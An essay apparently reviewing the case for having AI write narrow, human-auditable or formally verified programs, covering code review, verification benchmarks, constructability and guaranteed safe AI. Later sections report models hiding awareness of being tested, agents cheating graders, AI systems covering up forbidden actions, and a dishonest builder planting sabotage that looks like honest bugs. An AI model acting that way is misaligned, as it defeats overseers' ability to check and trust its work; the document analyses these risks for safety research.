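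Wentworth is right that a variable's name doesn't prove what it represents, but checking the name is often easier in code than in a network. An engineer could pause a StarCraft battle, print `melee`, and compare it with the units on the screen. They could also look up the meaning of the seventh number in the game's documentation or source code. Wentworth's argument is stronger for a robot program with a variable called `cup`, because its value comes from a vision network, and a cup is as hard to define in pixels as a palm tree.

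### Whether networks are the more readable option

The LessWrong writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that neural networks may be the easiest form of general intelligence to study. Like Millidge, 1a3orn thinks general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple connected units. Brains fit that description, but their cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of one connection takes a lot of work. Researchers can copy a digital network, read every weight exactly, and run it again with a single change.

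On this view, networks are hard to understand mainly because what they learn is so detailed. Text covers everything people can discuss, so any system that predicted it as well as GPT-4 does would contain about as much detail, whatever its form. 1a3orn also points to early successes in interpreting networks. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single internal value.

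These successes show that people can find and change particular things in a network, which is far from understanding all of it. The argument also applies only to general systems. A program that moves Stalkers around doesn't need to represent everything people can discuss, so it can be much simpler than GPT-4. If 1a3orn is right, readable code is realistic for narrow jobs but probably not for general intelligence.

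In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth concludes that a short learning program could exist but would become very complicated as it learned. Wyeth cites Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Someone who read the original code would know how the program learns but not what it had learned. One reply to the post gives the example that tires are usually black. Source code that included every such fact would be enormous, and a program without them would have to learn them and store them in data that nobody wrote.

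### When people can see the formula

It takes experiments to find out whether a readable system helps people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. The formula added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version with two factors or one with eight, and showed them either the formula or only its predictions. The two versions were about equally accurate and nearly always gave the same prediction after rounding.

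After 10 practice apartments, participants saw 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who could see the two-factor formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people using a hidden eight-factor formula followed theirs. On typical apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the prediction.

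The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the formula fail. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

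The researchers suspected that people overlooked how unusual the apartment was because the visible formula gave them too much to take in. The later experiments support this. People who estimated every price before seeing the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than people who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

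These participants were members of the public using a simple formula, and programmers reading code may behave differently. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that seeing how a system works can help people predict its output while making them worse at catching its mistakes. The mistake was also hard to see in the formula because it came from a missing comparison between bathrooms and bedrooms.

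### Faults that look like correct code

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses programmers' blog posts and similar sources to build a theory of reviewing AI-written code. These opinions can't show how many faults reviewers miss. Measuring that requires a test with known faults, like the one in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), although the reviewers in that test were AI models.

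The test used short Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five bugs in every run when they were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap year rule wrong for century years. In a second set, finding the bug required knowing what the function was for, and the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function in that set used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, Claude criticized an unrelated assumption that the data were sorted and said the calculation was correct.

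Some faults can't be found by any reviewer, human or machine, from the code alone. For example, if the one-year rate is 2% and the three-year rate is 4%, a straight line gives 3% for two years. Code can do that calculation correctly and still be wrong because the company's contracts require a curve. In one study, using four models from three families didn't solve the problem, and detection still ranged from 0% to 100% over 100 runs. The study covered only five functions, and Claude proposed the experiments, but the explanation applies much more widely.

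People may also have another AI do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the reviews made claims about the papers' code. One expert used Claude Code to check several such claims about one paper, and admitted not going through the code by hand to check another. A second expert thought an AI reviewer was right but couldn't be certain because they hadn't read all the code. A third said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code.

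These are individual comments, so they don't show how common the practice is. They also concern researchers' code, which agents may not have written. The case for readable AI depends heavily on how well people understand programs written by agents, but none of this evidence measures that, and the maintenance studies described earlier tested agents rather than people.

### More code than anyone can read

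Reviewing code also takes time. Suppose a colleague used to spend half an hour a day reading one engineer's code. If the engineer now contributes 45 times as much, as Anthropic reports for its own staff, reading it at the same speed would take 22.5 hours a day. The company would need nearly three full-time reviewers for each engineer, which would use up much of the labor that agents had saved.

People could read only a sample of the changes AI systems make. If they read a random tenth and always recognize a bad change, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20 bad ones (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), which is enough to reveal that an agent is careless. But if there is only one bad change, such as a hidden way into the system, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on general quality but a poor defense against a rare, serious fault. Reading the riskiest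 changes first would help if someone can identify them.

### Making programs shorter

A company could limit program length, since short programs are sometimes good enough. Zhang and colleagues print a program of about 20 lines for a battle of six Zealots against 24 smaller enemies, and programs for that battle won 99% of their games on average. The apartment formula was almost as accurate with two factors as with eight, and people found the shorter version much easier to predict.

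An agent can meet a limit on lines of code by packing several decisions into each line. The limit would also have to cover stored data and fitted numbers. Otherwise the hopper program would pass easily, because a few lines of code can use all 672,000 of its numbers. Some jobs can't fit within any comfortable limit. For those, the company would have to accept a worse program, divide the job into parts, or use a system that nobody can fully read.

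Another remedy is to make the agent simplify its work after every few changes. Asking for cleaner code wasn't enough in *SlopCodeBench*. Under a stricter procedure, the agent would delete one rule at a time, rerun the tests, and restore the rule only if the score drops. In the StarCraft program, this would remove the rules for marines without lowering the score.

However, the procedure could also remove rules that matter only in rare cases. Suppose a rule prevents a disaster in one game out of 500. A test of 100 games has only an 18% chance of including such a game (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18), so the procedure would usually delete the rule, making the program easier to read but more dangerous. Anyone using this method would therefore need to identify such rules in advance and protect them from deletion.

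### Tests and explanations

Tests let people check what a program does without reading how it does it, but they need a lot of cases to rule out rare failures. A program that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests. That is practical in a fast simulator but not with patients, and the tests must resemble the cases the program will meet. If an agent writes the tests too, a person should at least read those, since an agent that misunderstood the job may have put the same misunderstanding into both. (A formal proof covers every case, but somebody still has to check that it proves the right thing.)

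An AI system can also explain its code. The program for eight marines includes a comment on a rule that keeps them from all shooting at the same enemy. For each teammate likely to fire at an enemy, the rule subtracts 3 points from that enemy's expected health. According to the comment, a marine fires about every second step, so the rule counts half a shot per teammate. A shot does 6 points of damage, so a reader can verify where the 3 comes from.

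Many explanations are harder to verify, because a wrong comment doesn't cause an error when the program runs. The model may have misunderstood its own code or, in the worst case, may be trying to mislead the reader.

Records of how an agent developed a program can be more useful. For programs built from recordings, Zhang and colleagues had the agent record its evidence, the ideas it considered and its reasons for each decision. For the walking program that scored 3.7 out of 100, the agent gave a sensible-sounding reason for the design, which was that it would copy the actions that had led to good results. But the agent had also tested the design on situations resembling the start of a walk, where it had about 17% more error than a simpler one, and had left it unchanged. Those test results would have warned a reviewer who was otherwise reassured by the written reason.

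A company can test explanations instead of trusting them. It could give people only the explanation, ask them what the program will do in 50 new cases, and compare their answers with what it does. Good answers would show that the explanation helps people predict the program's behavior, but the apartment experiments suggest that this is not enough. The company should also plant known faults in some programs and have reviewers look for them, half with the explanation and half without. If reviewers with the explanation don't find more faults, it isn't helping them check the program, even if they think it is clear.

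## Building narrow auditable software as a safety strategy

Some researchers want to use capable AI mainly to write narrow programs. A company would keep its general model inside the lab, and people would check the programs it wrote and release only those that passed. Customers would get a scheduling program or a robot controller, for example, but would never interact with the model that wrote it.

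Skalse's 2023 proposal for readable AI code was one version of this idea. In an older version, each system only had to be narrow, even if no one could read it.

### From services to reviewed code

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of very advanced AI as a collection of services, whereas researchers had usually pictured a single mind pursuing goals. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), outline the argument. Research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate, and once it has, it can produce a translator, a route planner or a chip designer on request. The whole collection can then do what a general AI could do, although no single service can do everything. Drexler called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

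A service in Drexler's framework could be a trained network, such as a translator, so the framework limits what each system does without making it easier to understand.

By 2026 Drexler's forecast had come partly true. AI does a growing share of research and development, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling program for Google's data centers is the kind of service he described. But AI companies also sell the general models themselves, as agents that will attempt almost any task.

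Gédéon and Segerie (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, added the requirement that people be able to read the product. They also call their method "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program that others review before accepting it. A language model would start from plain code and propose one feature or correction at a time. People and other models would review each change and test it in simulation. If a program for scoring résumés turned out to mark women down, an engineer could find the part responsible and delete it without retraining anything. The program's history would show who or what had added that part, and why.

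Voyager wrote new skills for itself while it played Minecraft. Gédéon and Segerie would instead have people check the whole program before release, remove skills such as fighting humans, and prevent any learning afterward.

Their best evidence that this could work was Stockfish, a readable program that gained more than 700 Elo points before it adopted a neural network in 2020, while its code stayed about the same length. They also estimated how large a program with a person's knowledge would be. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, and at ten lines of code each that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. They meant this estimate to be encouraging, but a reviewer who read ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years to read that much code once.

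The prototype was much more modest and was still made of networks. It recognized flowers in photographs by combining several small ones, including one trained to find petals and one trained to find the disk in the middle. Gédéon reports that it was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%. A single small network trained in the usual way got 92%, making a third as many mistakes.

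Nobody seems to have published a larger prototype since. But one reader of the post remarked that anyone who has an AI tool write a text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier is already using the method. By that standard the method is now common, and the agent-written game programs of 2026 are bigger examples of it. However, they lack the review of every change, which was supposed to make them safe.

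### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is the most demanding version of the strategy. Skalse and other researchers introduced the term in 2024 for systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

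Take a warehouse cart that travels at 2 meters per second and whose brakes take 2 meters per second off its speed every second. The world model includes the formula for stopping distance:

speed² / (2 × braking) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 meter

The specification is that the cart never hits a person standing in its path. If the program brakes as soon as the person is 1.2 meters away, a verifier can prove that on a dry floor the cart always stops with 20 centimeters to spare. That proof is still valid after somebody spills water, but it doesn't cover the wet floor. If the water halves the braking, the cart needs 2 meters to stop and hits the person at about 1.3 meters per second.

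A richer world model could assign a probability to wet floors, and the verifier could then prove an upper limit on the chance of a collision, but somebody would still have to find out how often the floor is wet. Gédéon and Segerie were skeptical of relying on proofs for this reason, since the model of reality has to be very detailed and extremely accurate. Their alternative, testing and review, avoids this problem but provides no such guarantee.

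The three components have advanced unevenly. Software verifiers are good and improving, and AI systems have become much better at writing the proofs that these verifiers check. Nobody has a world model of a busy street that would support a comparable proof. But many programs hardly need a world model, because they only transform data, and a specification can describe the correct output directly.

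### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a computer can check, that a program satisfies a specification. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give an example from a small banking program. It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. In simplified form, the specification is:

```
for every account and every ledger:
    if the account is not in the ledger,
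    then balance(account, create(account, ledger)) = 0
```

In other words, a new account starts with nothing in it. Suppose the ledger is a list, `create` puts the new account at the front with a balance of zero, and `balance` searches from the front and returns the first match. A search for the new account always matches the first entry, so `balance` returns zero no matter what the rest of the list contains. This argument covers ledgers of every length, which no number of tests could do, and Lean checks each step.

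A version of `create` that throws the old ledger away and returns a new one containing only the new account would satisfy the specification, but it would delete every other customer's balance. A second specification, that all other balances stay the same, would rule this out. But neither specification covers a clerk "creating" an account that already exists. In that case, the first version of `create` puts a zero at the front of the list and the customer's balance disappears.

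The proof also doesn't cover how long the program takes to run, whether the clerk had permission, or whether the computer running the program works properly. For what it does cover, the proof is far stronger than testing, but people have to decide what it should cover.

### How well AI writes verified code

In early tests, models received an existing program and had to supply missing parts of the proof. One such test, DafnyBench, has 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier works out many proof steps by itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68% of them and that later results are substantially higher.

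A much larger benchmark, with over 12,000 problems, followed in 2025. Each problem gives the model a formal specification, and the model must write code that passes the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) puts the share of problems solved by at least one tested model at 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean. The best single model in Lean, GPT-5, solved 17.9%. Lean usually requires the author to spell out more of the proof, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the other two.

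Models then improved quickly on real software. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested them on proofs about existing Rust systems. With the same agent software, success ranged from 17% to 94% depending on the model. People had divided the harder proofs into lemmas, or intermediate results. Without that help, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%.

Ye and colleagues set a harder task, in which agents had to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole projects, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. There were ten projects that no agent finished, even in an easier version where the code was supplied. Stronger models have come out since, and some of the agents were still writing when time ran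 out, so these numbers probably understate what AI can do now.

An unfinished project is a bigger problem than the 87.3% figure suggests, because the proof may be missing due to an error in the code. Agents did worst on specifications about the output as a whole, such as that it accounts for every relevant input, and failed 47.1% of those. But freedom to choose the code sometimes helped. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that it could prove correct, which is a good trade wherever speed doesn't matter much.

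In all these tests, people had approved the specifications. If AI writes those too, "verified" may mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that has a model write a program in Dafny before converting it to Python. On a standard set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would eventually stop. Only 1.9% tied the result to a definition in a separate specification. The earlier system was never meant to prove more than these basic properties, so the problem is treating the 99.1% acceptance rate as a measure of success.

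Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects programs that aren't tied to a specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% did on another. A specification can be too weak to exclude wrong answers. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, a model might specify only that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 would then pass verification, even when the list is 5, 3, 7. On the harder set of problems, only 7.8% of the system's attempts succeeded from start to finish.

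### Whether to explain the network instead

Replacing networks with programs is more attractive if nobody can explain the networks. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break language models into understandable components and describe how these work together. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey) announced a shift toward research that should help with safety within about 18 months, and acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that an explanation of a terabyte-sized model may never be short enough for a person to grasp.

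This supports the strategy, but less than it might seem to. Lindsey's team also had a more immediate reason to change course: Anthropic needed help investigating and catching misbehavior in its current models. And incomplete explanations can be useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe in words a list of the model's internal numbers, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The reconstruction can only be accurate if the description carries real information. The method revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't mention it. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such descriptions, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

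In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more hopeful about networks themselves. Researchers had found almost no understandable units in the last layer of a well-known image network. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the units there are easy to interpret, and that the same may be largely true of the biggest language models. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, networks would have some advantages of readable code but also its main difficulty, which is that a person who understands each part may still not be able to predict what the whole will do.

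A better argument for the strategy is that a narrow program can do very few things. Skalse's medical program, for example, could recommend only the treatments on its list. General models, meanwhile, are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that newer ones solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading it.

The limits are less clear for machines that move. Gédéon imagined a household robot that could put plates in the dishwasher but lacked the capacity to kill. Its code might contain no command for attacking anyone, but a robot strong enough to lift a cast-iron pan could still kill someone by dropping it on their head.

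### The builder is still a general AI

A general model kept in the lab can still do harm there. Gédéon and Segerie would confine the coding model and treat it as untrusted, using methods from AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to cause harm. But their working assumption was that they could neglect "deep deception", in which a model hides its real aims from the people testing it. That assumption is harder to make in 2026. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. On a smaller scale, of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 14% because the agent had tried to cheat.

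A dishonest builder could also hide something in the program. One reader of the Constructability post pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write malicious code that looks innocent. The best entries can pass for honest mistakes, so a reviewer trying to rule out sabotage has to rule out practically every bug. The reader suggested strict coding rules like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which require every loop to have a fixed maximum number of iterations and forbid functions that call themselves. Such rules leave fewer places to hide malicious code and let software check more of the program.

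Proofs are a stronger safeguard against a dishonest builder because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. But a proof that a payroll program adds correctly doesn't rule out an extra line that sends everyone's salary to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. So the strategy works best against a dishonest builder if people first restrict what the program can reach, such as the network or other files, and then prove properties of what it can still do.

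This strategy also reduces exposure, because a confined model that works for a few dozen engineers has fewer opportunities to do harm than millions of copies acting on customers' behalf. This benefit depends entirely on the model staying confined.

### Wrong specifications and bad combinations

Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand and still missed errors. They therefore let agents submit a different kind of proof, showing that no program could meet a specification or that several specifications conflicted. For example, one specification might require new accounts to start at zero while another requires every account to hold at least $10. These proofs exposed several mistakes the reviewers had missed.

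This method finds contradictions but not omissions, such as the missing rule about other customers' balances. To find omissions, Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing the specification on answers that people know to be wrong. If it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, it is too weak. This check is useful because people generally find it easier to think of a wrong answer than to define a right one perfectly, but it can't catch a danger that nobody thought of.

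Programs that each meet their specifications can still cause harm when used together. Suppose a hospital's laboratory program reports the latest known level of a drug in a patient's blood, and its dosing program doubles the daily dose whenever the reported level is low. Both programs work as specified, but if a low reading comes in on Friday and the laboratory is closed all weekend, the dosing program uses that same reading each day and raises the dose from 10 milligrams to 20, then 40, then 80.

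MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software* describes one remedy. Developers would build software from "concepts", which each do one job, and "synchronizations", which are explicit rules for how the concepts fit together. The hospital's rule might be that the dose can change only after a new blood test. A reviewer could find this rule in one place instead of split between two programs.

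That deals with connections that developers put in the code, but two programs can also affect each other through the patient's body or through a market, and only a world model could show that. AI agents are also worst at proofs about a whole system, judging by Ye and colleagues' results. Among Drexler's services, a program that sets goals for hundreds of others and orders new ones as needed would in effect be a general agent, even if every part had passed its check. Gédéon rates the route through AI services as very safe, but unstable in the very long run.

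### Competitors who skip the checking

A company that sells its general model directly gets to market sooner, and with a more capable product, than one that keeps the model in the lab and sells only the narrow software it builds. Gédéon and Segerie want an international agreement to keep powerful models in the lab. They admit that the world doesn't seem to be heading toward one, but argue that coordination is necessary whether or not anyone adopts their plan.

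A company that builds narrow, auditable software could win on price in some markets. Programs are cheaper to run than general models for repetitive work, and AI labor makes proofs cheaper to write. GPT-5.5's typical project in *Vero* had about 65 lines of code and over 1,000 lines of proof. At human wages, few companies would pay for 16 lines of proof per line of code. But a lower price won't help where customers want one assistant that can do everything.

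The strategy can make particular services safer without any agreement between competitors. A bank that uses verified software, for example, protects its own customers even if no other bank does. As a defense against dangerous general AI, the strategy does need agreement, because a lab that keeps its general model confined doesn't protect the public from another lab's model.

### Where it fits

The strategy looks strongest for cryptography, bank ledgers, and programs that read files from untrusted sources. People can state most of what these programs should do, and the inputs are data rather than events in the world. An attacker can also choose the one input that nobody tested, so a proof that covers every input is very valuable. Ye and colleagues point out that engineers had already verified cryptographic code and operating system kernels before AI could help. In these fields, AI mainly has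 to make an established method cheaper.

Controllers for carts, elevators and industrial machinery are a harder case but still promising. Physics gives engineers a fairly good model of how these machines behave, and a machine can check some of the model's assumptions as it runs. The warehouse cart, for example, could measure its own braking and slow down when the floor seemed slippery. The prospects in medicine are more mixed, because a hospital can prove that its dosing program never exceeds a listed maximum but can't prove that the treatment suits the patient.

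Checked programs have the worst prospects in household robots, open-ended advice and scientific research. A household robot needs to recognize thousands of things that nobody can define exactly, and the Constructability prototype lost 16 percentage points on flowers alone. For advice and research, nobody can even write a specification of good advice or an important discovery for the verifier to use. People also especially want a general model for these jobs, so the pressure to deploy one directly is greatest there.
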